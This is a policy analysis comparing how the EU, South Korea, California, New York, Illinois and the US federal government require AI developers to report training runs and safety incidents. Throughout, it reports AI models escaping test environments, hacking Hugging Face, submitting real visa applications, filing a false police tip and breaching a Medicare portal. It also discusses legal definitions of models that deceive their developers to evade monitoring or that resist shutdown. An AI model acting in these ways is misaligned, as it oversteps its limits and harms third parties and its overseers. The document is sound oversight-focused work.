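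The office has also opened a confidential channel for people who work with providers to report violations. IAPS, Chaudhry and Palisade Research had asked BIS for a similar channel. It may be the office's most useful tool for detecting undeclared training runs, since engineers on a project know how many chips it uses.

### The Digital Omnibus and the missing number

In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. From 2 December 2026, it also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. These are the changes listed in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*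 (2026).

The omnibus did not change the notification requirement in Article 52. The official text marks passages that the omnibus added or amended, and Article 52 has no such marks. A company that heard only that the EU had delayed the AI Act could easily have assumed, wrongly, that the delay also covered notification for its next training run.

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but sets no date for the first edition. In its announcement about enforcement, the Commission neither mentions such a list nor says how many notifications it has received. Some discretion is reasonable while a model is in training, because competitors could learn from an entry that a large run was under way. That reason mostly disappears once the model is on sale. A list of released models would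 let outsiders notice a missing one and alert the AI Office, which has few other ways of learning about it.

### South Korea's threshold

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 applies to AI systems whose cumulative training compute reaches a level set by presidential decree. The decree sets this level at 10^26 operations, the same as the BIS draft and ten times the EU threshold.

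The South Korean decree covers a system only if it exceeds the 10^26 threshold, uses the most advanced technology and poses a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, safety or basic rights. A company above the threshold can therefore take the view that its system isn't dangerous enough and that it has no obligations to the government. In the EU, by contrast, crossing the compute threshold creates a presumption that the provider has to rebut.

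A company that meets all the conditions must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and must have arrangements for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. It must then submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The act leaves the details of submission to a ministerial notice and sets no deadline, whereas the EU gives developers two weeks from the day they know a model will meet its threshold. Because a company can't report the results of a risk assessment before doing one, the duty is a poor way for the ministry to learn of a model early. However, the ministry gets more substantive information than the compute figure submitted in the EU.

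Large foreign companies without an office in South Korea must appoint a local representative, who submits the results for them. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000. For a developer that can pay for 10^26 operations, that is trivial next to the EU's fines of up to 3% of turnover. The ministry promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. To fine a company for failing to submit results, it would also have to investigate, order the company to correct the failure and find that it had disobeyed.

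The ministry published a draft of the decree for comment in November 2025. Civic groups objected that the threshold was so high that the safety duties might apply to nobody, and contrasted it with the EU's lower one. Companies, especially start-ups, mostly worried about vague definitions elsewhere in the law and the cost of complying. The ministry wanted to keep regulation to a minimum while South Korea's own AI industry was catching up, and it kept the threshold at 10^26.

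The civic groups seem to have been right about the immediate effect. When the law came into force, officials said that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the conditions. Yet eleven months earlier, Epoch AI had estimated that Grok-3 was trained with more than 10^26 operations. Either the additional conditions excluded Grok-3 or the ministry did not accept an outside estimate of its compute. When a developer publishes no figure, the ministry has little besides such estimates to rely on.

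## Reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois

California uses the same threshold as South Korea, 10^26 operations. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and was the first law of its kind in the United States. Large developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they manage their models' most serious risks, and developers must report certain incidents to the state. Unlike the EU, California doesn't require developers to notify it before training, so state officials may first hear of a model when its developer releases it. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027.

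### Which developers California covers

Coverage under SB 53 depends on both the model and the company's income. A "frontier model" is a foundation model that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online copy of the act. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. The law therefore excludes the giant weather model that the BIS draft would have covered.

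A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that have the same owner. Only large frontier developers have to write a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of risk.

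The count of operations includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Stages that are each below the threshold can therefore exceed it together, which they could not under the BIS draft. The act doesn't mention synthetic data, so it is unclear whether a developer must count the computation used to generate it. The European Commission's guidelines require this for private synthetic data.

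The wording leaves a gap when one company builds on another's model. Suppose a developer stops training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights, and a start-up then trains the model further with 2 × 10^24. The finished model has used 1.01 × 10^26 operations in total, which arguably makes it a frontier model. But the definition of a frontier developer depends on how much computing "the person has used, or intends to use", and the start-up used about 2% of the total. The start-up therefore seems to have no duties, and neither does the original developer, whose model stayed below the threshold.

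The revenue test has a time lag. A company that earned $400 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028, even if it released many powerful models before then. A laboratory funded by investors could stay below the limit for years. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for one training run at the threshold cost $70 million, which a company with no sales could easily afford. However, the test also counts affiliates' revenue, which stops a rich company from avoiding the heavier duties by moving its research into a subsidiary.

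Most of the act's duties apply to individual frontier models, not to everything a frontier developer builds. This matters more now that Sam McCandlish has said that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If Anthropic has trained even one larger model, it is a frontier developer, but it would not have to publish a transparency report for a smaller model or tell the state about an incident involving one. The act only encourages developers to report such incidents. BIS, by contrast, could have asked about a company's smaller models once a single training run had brought the company under its rule.

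### What the public gets and what the state gets

| Document | Who must produce it | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Reviewed yearly; material changes published within 30 days | The public |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | By the time a new or substantially modified frontier model is released | The public |
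| Summary of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses | The state |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | The state |
| Urgent disclosure of an incident | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police |

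The framework must explain, among other things, how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights. The company writes the framework itself, but the attorney general can sue if the company violates it. The threat of a lawsuit makes the company's commitments more credible, but also gives it a reason to commit to less.

A smaller developer's transparency report need only give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and the company's website and a way to contact it. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. Companies can remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

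The act defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaped the control of its developer or user.

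The summaries of internal use address a weakness in the EU's law, which can miss a model that a company never puts on the market. A company may use its best model for months to write code or do research before releasing it, and California's officials should learn something about the risks during that time. But the requirement is loose, because it covers a summary of "any assessment", and a company that does few assessments has little to report. A company can also replace the three-month schedule with its own by writing to the state, which leaves the frequency of reports, a point commenters disputed in 2024, largely to the developer.

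The act recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

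Under this definition, if a spy stole the weights of a leading model, the developer would have to tell the state only if somebody was hurt or one of the other categories applied. This omission is surprising, and signatories of the EU's code of practice must report such a theft. SB 53's whistleblower protections use a slightly broader definition, which also covers tampering with weights or stealing them if this damages property.

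The act's fines are modest. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer, which is 0.2% of the revenue above which a company counts as large. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the act sets no penalty if they don't. The attorney general might still be able to sue them under the state's general law against unlawful business practices.

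### Filing and confidentiality

Reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to disasters. According to its reporting page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, companies submit incident reports and internal-use summaries through a secure portal at its California Cybersecurity Integration Center. Members of the public can use the portal too. This arrangement is closer to what SIIA had wanted from BIS than the ordinary email address in the federal draft.

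An incident report need only include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A report this short is quick to complete and would reveal less if stolen than answers to BIS's long questionnaire would have, but it may also give the state too little to act on.

California's statute itself exempts incident reports, internal-use assessments and whistleblowers' reports from the California Public Records Act, the state's equivalent of FOIA, whereas BIS had left the question of exemption to the courts. The state constitution requires the Legislature to justify such a limit on public access, and the Legislature's reason was that disclosure could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident.

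The exemption lets the office refuse a request for a report, but it doesn't forbid officials to disclose one. The act limits access to internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know, but sets no such limit for incident reports. The office and the attorney general may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after strongly considering trade secrets and security. A copy in a federal agency's files would come under FOIA, and the agency would have to rely on the federal exemptions to withhold it. Internal-use summaries aren't on the list of documents that officials may pass on, so the state has no express authority to show them to federal experts who might understand them better.

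From 1 January 2027 the office must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised and combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. Johnson (2025), a reporter for the news site CalMatters, points out that the public will therefore not learn which models were involved. But so few companies are covered that a description of a distinctive incident could still identify the developer. The attorney general must produce a similar yearly report on what whistleblowers have disclosed.

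### A hack that developers did not have to report

The first serious test of the incident rules was the Hugging Face hack of late July 2026, which began when two models escaped from OpenAI's internal testing. California concluded that the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI disclosed it anyway, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days.

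The state's answer follows from the definition. The act covers a cyberattack without human oversight, but only if it threatens more than 50 people or $1 billion of property. Nobody appears to have been injured, which rules out the categories that require death or injury. The deception category comes closest, because a test environment is one of the developer's controls. But that category requires the models to have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI, and breaking out through a software flaw might not involve deception.

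On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had originally opposed. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the changes would require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, including conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger protection against models that bypass a developer's own security controls.

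The change OpenAI requested would have covered the Hugging Face hack without anyone having to show injury or a billion dollars of damage. It would not cover a human thief who copied a company's weights, so it fixes only part of the definition. Still, the request is evidence about the burden of reporting. OpenAI had just been through such an incident when it asked for a broader duty, so it presumably did not expect that duty to be unmanageable.

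Without an incident report, state officials turned to other powers. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI for more details about its models' security and risks (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, 2 October). In November he sued the company, arguing that a lack of safeguards had led to the hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). Officials can demand far more in a subpoena than the four items on the incident form. But this subpoena came about two months after the event, and only because OpenAI had disclosed the hack. If a company kept quiet about a similar incident, Bonta might have nothing to investigate.

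### What California has still to decide

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, a guide by Scott Singer and twelve co-authors to putting SB 53 into practice. It presents the law as a way to gather evidence. Companies choose and disclose their own safety practices, the government checks what they claim, and lawmakers can then write better rules than they could today. One author has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under the law, and another has joined Anthropic, which submits them.

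The Carnegie report lists which companies the law should cover as an unsettled question. The California Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, whether the test for coverage is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

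A developer knows its planned compute before training, but outsiders can rarely check the figure. Revenue is an easier criterion to verify, at least for a listed company, but it doesn't indicate what a model can do.

According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department accepted public comments only until 1 June 2026 and warned that it might publish them with the senders' names. The Hugging Face hack in July and McCandlish's statement in December came after that deadline, so the department will have to look beyond the comments to consider the strongest recent evidence that the 10^26 threshold is too high. Anthropic has recommended 10^25. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted 33 publicly disclosed models at or above that level from 12 developers, as Rijo reports. A threshold of 10^25 would therefore have covered at most 12 companies by that count,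 and the revenue test would have exempted the smaller ones from the heavier duties. The number of models is rising quickly, but each company needs only one framework for all its covered models.

The second question is how the state should sort incident reports. The act requires the Office of Emergency Services to review reports from developers and allows it to review reports from the public. That is a sensible start, because a public portal will attract complaints about ordinary chatbot errors. But a member of the public may be the first to notice a real incident. Hugging Face, for example, was the victim of the July hack rather than the developer involved. The office would do well to prioritise reports from organisations that have been attacked, even though the act makes reviewing them optional.

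The Carnegie report also concludes that California will have to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. This is difficult partly because SB 53 defines incidents narrowly and gives the office no power to ask follow-up questions. BIS could have kept asking until it was satisfied, but a California developer that has filed four short answers "may" amend them and doesn't have to. To learn how a model escaped, the office has to rely on the company's cooperation or an investigation by the attorney general.

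State officials have already begun to plan a stricter system. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered agencies to develop AI safety regulations, two years after vetoing a tougher bill, as Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, reported. The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they include:

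- broader incident reporting;
- safety standards set by the state, with independent testing during training, development and deployment;
- verified plans for containing and shutting down a model, and a state power to order an emergency shutdown;
- a power to limit the use of AI that designs its own successor without human input.

The shutdown power would go well beyond a reporting duty because it would let officials stop a model. But it would still depend on reporting, since officials can't order a company to stop something they don't know about. The broader incident rules are therefore probably the most urgent item on the list, and they would be among the easiest to draft. However, they require an amendment to the act, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so a successor will have to sign it.

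The case for moving more slowly is that nobody yet knows which safety standards work. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey argues for starting with compulsory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. These are good reasons to be cautious about technical standards, but much weaker reasons to keep the definition of an incident narrow. Wider reporting is itself a form of transparency, and it would help lawmakers find out which standards they need.

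### What New York adds

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, known as the RAISE Act, began as a tougher bill. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it imposed broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her counter-proposal copied SB 53 almost word for word, and legislators then restored some stricter terms through negotiation, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and the amended version on 27 March 2026.

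The compute and revenue thresholds are the same as California's, but developers have much less time to report an incident. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, they must report it within 72 hours of determining or reasonably believing that it happened, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The starting point of a reporting deadline matters as much as its length. Suppose that on 3 March 2027 a developer's engineers have good reason to think a model has deceived them to avoid their monitoring, and that they prove it on 17 March. If the incident qualifies in both states, New York's report is due on 6 March. California's is due 15 days after "discovering" the incident, which could mean 18 March if counted from the first well-founded suspicion or 1 April if counted from the proof. In the second case, New York might receive its report 26 days before California.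 New York's "reasonably believing" wording specifies when the clock starts, which Chaudhry's proposal to BIS had left open.

New York's shorter deadline of 72 hours helps only if an incident is reportable. If the state's definition of a critical safety incident follows California's, it would also exclude an event like the Hugging Face hack, so the deadline would not apply.

In New York, reports go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The choice makes some sense because banks already have to notify the department of cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours. Large frontier developers must file disclosure statements with the office and pay fees that cover its costs, according to the bill-tracking service BillTrack50. Civil penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Paypers reports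 in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that registration is already open.

Registration gives New York a list of the companies that consider themselves covered, which California lacks. The office can compare that list with public estimates of training compute and ask why a company is missing. It still won't know about individual training runs before they happen unless companies have to include them in their disclosure statements. The fees should also help pay for enough staff to read the reports.

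New York also requires confidential quarterly summaries of risks from internal use. PolicyRisk describes reports to the office as confidential and exempt from public-records requests. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found whistleblower protections in most of the frameworks it compared, but not in New York's RAISE Act. An employee who knows that a company has hidden an incident therefore has more protection under California's law.

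The Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the act. New York agencies normally must publish a proposed rule and accept comments for 60 days, so companies and researchers should be able to comment on the details, as they did with BIS in 2024. The department's rules could specify what a disclosure statement contains, how the office stores it and what evidence amounts to a reasonable belief. In the text published by the New York State Senate, the disclosure statements and the rulemaking power each have their own section. SB 53 has no equivalent of either, apart from a limited power for California's emergency office to recognise federal reporting standards.

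### What Illinois adds

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also covers safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports. Its main addition is an annual independent audit of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), calls SB 315 the first state law to require such an audit.

The main weakness of all these reporting duties is that the developer decides what to write. An auditor with access to a company's records could address this by comparing its incident log with what it told the state, or by checking whether its staff followed the published framework. But an auditor who arrives in early 2028 may be looking at an incident from the previous spring, and the model involved could be obsolete by then. Audits are therefore better at discouraging false or incomplete reports than at giving officials timely news.

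To meet Illinois's requirement to hire auditors, companies will also need to find ones who understand frontier models and don't depend on the companies for their income. California may end up supplying some of them, because it recently passed one law that sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems and another that creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence. The Governor of California recommends compulsory independent oversight, but SB 53 currently requires developers only to describe how they use third parties.

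### How much of the work is duplicated?

Companies that operate nationwide may have to deal with all three states. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes New York's law as creating another "unique state standard", mainly because of its 72-hour deadline. Defenders of the state laws can answer that New York rewrote its act to match California's, so a company already covered by one has little new to learn. The two laws compare as follows:

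| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Model | More than 10^26 operations | The same |
| Revenue for the heavier duties | Above $500 million in the previous year | The same |
| Ordinary incident report | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Internal-use summary | Every three months, or the company's own schedule | Quarterly |
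| Disclosure statement and fee | No | Yes |
| Company follows an approved federal standard for incidents | State need not receive the report | State must receive the same report at the same time |

The reply is largely correct about the definitions and the contents of the reports. The legislatures' statements of purpose are also nearly identical. Both declare an intent "to create more transparency" and continue with the same passage about developers taking due care, except that California introduces it with "but" and New York with "and". New York's incident form requires the same four items as California's, according to IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry. A company that writes a report for New York in three days can send the same one to California twelve days early. The different deadlines therefore create less extra work than they seem to, but they make New York's deadline the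 effective one for everybody.

The differences in the last two rows of the table are more burdensome. A disclosure statement is a separate document with no Californian counterpart. If the federal government introduced an adequate reporting rule, California's office could accept compliance with it in place of the state's own rule, and a developer could then file a single federal report. New York would still require the developer to send the state a copy. Sending a copy takes little time, but requiring one defeats part of the purpose of recognising a federal standard.

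The laws could also diverge. California's Department of Technology will reconsider the definitions every year, and New York does not have to follow its changes. If California lowered its threshold to 10^25 operations and New York kept 10^26, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 would be a frontier model in California but not in New York. New York's rules could create further differences, for example by requiring a particular format for risk summaries. Illinois's audits add work that the other two states do not require, although a careful auditor could examine compliance with all three laws in one visit. SB 53 prevents further duplication within California by barring cities and counties from adopting their own rules on the catastrophic risks of frontier models.

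A federal law that overrode the state laws would end the duplication, and California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Without such a law, the states could agree on a common form and deadline without changing who is covered. New York's 72-hour deadline would be the natural choice if a first report needs only four short answers and the company can correct them later.

Reporting the same incident to three states creates a security risk that complaints about paperwork tend to overlook, because each state keeps its own copy of the report, which gives an attacker another target. A shared portal with separate access for each state would let companies file once and leave two fewer databases to defend, but the states would have to protect it better than any of them now needs to protect its own database.

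## US federal arrangements since 2025

No federal law requires developers to tell the government that they are training a large model. Since President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, federal officials have learned about new models mainly from companies that choose to show them, usually once a model is finished or nearly finished. Four arrangements do some of what the BIS rule would have done.

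| | What triggers disclosure | When | Who receives it | Stated protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements | A company's agreement with the Commerce Department's AI centre | Before and after release; no public deadline | The centre, with testers from other agencies | Testing in classified settings is possible |
| Pre-release review | A classified test of a model's hacking ability | Up to 30 days before selected partners get the model | Several federal agencies | Confidentiality, security and limits on use |
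| White House accord | Signing it | Safety team and auditor by 31 December 2026 | The company's own board and auditors | No public terms |
| Statement of 9 October 2026 | An "incident", undefined | "Immediately" | The White House task force, those affected and the public | None |

### Testing agreements with the Commerce Department

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, tests models under agreements with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding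 Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards weakened or removed, so testers can see what the model would do for someone who bypassed those safeguards. Under the BIS draft, companies would have submitted only a written account of their own tests. CAISI therefore probably learns more about dangerous abilities than BIS would have.

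The agreements are much less useful for early warning. NIST's notice gives no deadline for offering a model and does not specify whether a company must offer every model. It also mentions no duty to disclose the size of a planned training run, the location of a cluster or the measures that protect the weights. A company may volunteer this information, since the agreements support information-sharing, but CAISI has no evident way to require it.

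### Review before release

President Trump created a second route on 2 June 2026 with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, agencies must develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out or help with cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily let the government examine a covered model.

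This is a capability trigger, which the Center for Data Innovation asked BIS to adopt in 2024. Keeping the test classified makes it harder for developers to tune a model to score just below the threshold. But it also means that outsiders can't tell which models the framework covers, and developers have to ask whether theirs are included. The test measures only cyber abilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping with biological weapons might not qualify.

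The order allows access for up to 30 days before the developer gives the model to other "trusted partners", organisations chosen for early access partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure. According to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14.

The federal review can begin at most thirty days before a developer gives a model to its first partners, which is late in the model's development. The developer in the EU example notified the European Commission on 24 March, started pre-training on 1 April and finished on 30 May. If it gave the model to its first partners on 1 July, the federal review could begin on 1 June at the earliest, almost ten weeks after the Commission was notified. The order does let developers ask about models still under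 development, so a company could choose to make contact sooner.

Officials showed the finished or nearly finished framework to Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies on 4 August. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials do not plan to publish it. Outsiders know of its contents only through leaks. According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, the framework applies to closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Officials reportedly asked companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible.

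Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. That is a strange gap if the purpose is to find problems before release, because nobody can recall published weights. The EU's recital on early notification includes such models for this reason.

The White House order requires "appropriate" confidentiality, cybersecurity and protection against insiders, as well as limits on how officials use what they receive. Nolan's sources add that the government will hold submitted models in high-security environments and log access in detail. Reports also mention limits on employees' access, which Nolan takes to mean the developer's own staff. The phrase could equally refer to government employees who handle the submitted copy, which would fit the order's requirement for protection against insiders.

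The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a company whose secrets leaked despite these protections would have to rely on a separate agreement or on statutes such as the Trade Secrets Act. But some of these voluntary submissions, unlike compulsory BIS reports, might qualify for the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information programme and its exemption from FOIA, if a model's weaknesses count as information about critical infrastructure.

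The review seems less voluntary in practice than on paper. The order rules out using this section to create a licensing or preclearance requirement, and Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as "voluntary in form". Yet in the same month the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took both models off the market until the company had worked with officials on their security, as Forlini recounts. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, calls this use of export controls unprecedented. It gives developers who saw it happen a good reason to accept invitations to voluntary reviews.

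The order also set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) says it lets AI developers and providers of essential services share vulnerabilities that advanced models have found. The clearinghouse gives officials an indirect sign of how good the models have become at hacking, but it does not report on the models themselves.

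### The White House accord and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but did not sign the accord.

The accord deals with how companies govern themselves through internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes part of the accord as "police yourselves". Eastland (2026), in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*, reported that the precautions concern cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unintended actions by models,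 and that the agreement is nonbinding, though Trump called it "morally binding".

The White House announced the first deadlines two months later, on 3 December 2026. It said that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Reuters names SpaceX, which owns xAI, as the sixth company.

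An auditor who starts work on 1 January will have no common standard to audit against for up to a month. Four weeks is also a short time to find an auditor who understands frontier models and is independent of the company. Illinois, by comparison, has given developers until 2028 to have their first compulsory audit.

How much the government learns from audits depends mainly on who receives the results, which is still uncertain. A report that goes only to a company's board may improve the company without informing officials. According to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, may let the leading companies supervise themselves further by setting up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Such a body could collect reports from its members, but officials would then get their information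 second-hand.

Clayton chairs the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that Trump created alongside the accord. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI. That period ends on 12 February 2027. At its first meeting, the task force commissioned a report on AI's risks and did not discuss new laws or rules.

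### The statement of 9 October 2026

On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form. When that failed to load, it found the real one (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of the applications.

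The task force's leaders responded the next day with a statement that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. They called this "not optional" and "a critical national security obligation". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full text and reports that the statement applies to all AI companies, not only the six that signed the accord.

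Despite its wording, the statement almost certainly creates no legal duty. It cites no statute or regulation, and officials cannot impose a new obligation on private companies just by announcing it. The only agreement it mentions is a memorandum of understanding with the leading laboratories, presumably the nonbinding accord. Seven weeks later, Fischer and Presta (2026) found in *AI Goes Off Script* that no federal law clearly required companies to report when their models break out.

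The administration did have a firmer basis available, section 705 of the Defense Production Act, but the statement did not use it.

Curi and colleagues also point out that the statement specified no penalty. The government does have some indirect leverage. Andrew Ferguson, one of the task force's leaders, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against deceptive business practices and might treat a company's broken public promise to report as deceptive. Criminal law is hard to apply because the main federal hacking statute requires intentional access without authorisation. Fischer and Presta argue that when an AI system acts by itself, no person is clearly responsible.

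"Incident" was also undefined, but a definition followed a week later. On 16 October NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for companies that train and test AI agents. Their guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and thereby compromises the limits or oversight its operator had set. The definition applies whether or not anyone outside the company is affected, but excludes events caused mainly by an attacker's instructions.

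This federal definition is voluntary and far broader than California's mandatory one, which requires injury, catastrophic risk or deception of the developer. The Hugging Face hack would easily meet the federal definition, and Hoefer suggests that the visa applications would too. The guidance also creates a way to share near-misses with the three agencies, and it asks companies to preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with and work out the root cause.

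Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, is building the federal reporting system, which should also cover breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The system needs at least a proper address where companies can send reports. When an OpenAI agent breached a portal for Australian Medicare statistics, the company waited a month after discovering the breach and then emailed a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta. OpenAI later apologised for waiting until it had finished its own investigation.

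Even an immediate report can come very late if the company is slow to notice the incident. Anthropic discovered the visa applications in late September, four or five months after the first. In July, another of its models sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, which the company also detected in late September. A reporting deadline measured from discovery would have saved a week or so, while better monitoring could have saved months. The guidance on logs may therefore matter more than the word "immediately".

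A month after its stern statement, the task force tried an incentive. At a White House meeting on 12 November, officials urged agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for at least the next 12 months, so that fear of enforcement would not discourage reports. Eastland heard this from an administration official who did not want to be named. The idea is reasonable, since a candid report can show what engineers knew and when. But federal agencies can't stop customers or states from suing, and California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack that same month.

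The meeting also considered how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks on them, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). The 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats was then close to expiring. If Congress lets it lapse, companies will lose one of their legal protections for sharing these reports while the task force is asking for more of them.

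### Bills in Congress

The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would turn the October demand into law. Developers of certain models would have to report incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering them, and the department would have 48 hours to pass the most dangerous cases to Congress. Reportable incidents would include a model trying to evade control, gain unauthorised access or resist being shut down. InternetUA's *У США хочуть зобов’язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives a maximum fine of $2 million.

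If the bill's seven-day limit had applied to the visa applications, a discovery in late September would have required Anthropic to report by 7 October at the latest, the day before it contacted the State Department. The bill would avoid the main defect in California's law because it does not depend on anyone being hurt. However, it would leave the Commerce Department to decide which models are covered, the question on which the 2024 commenters disagreed most.

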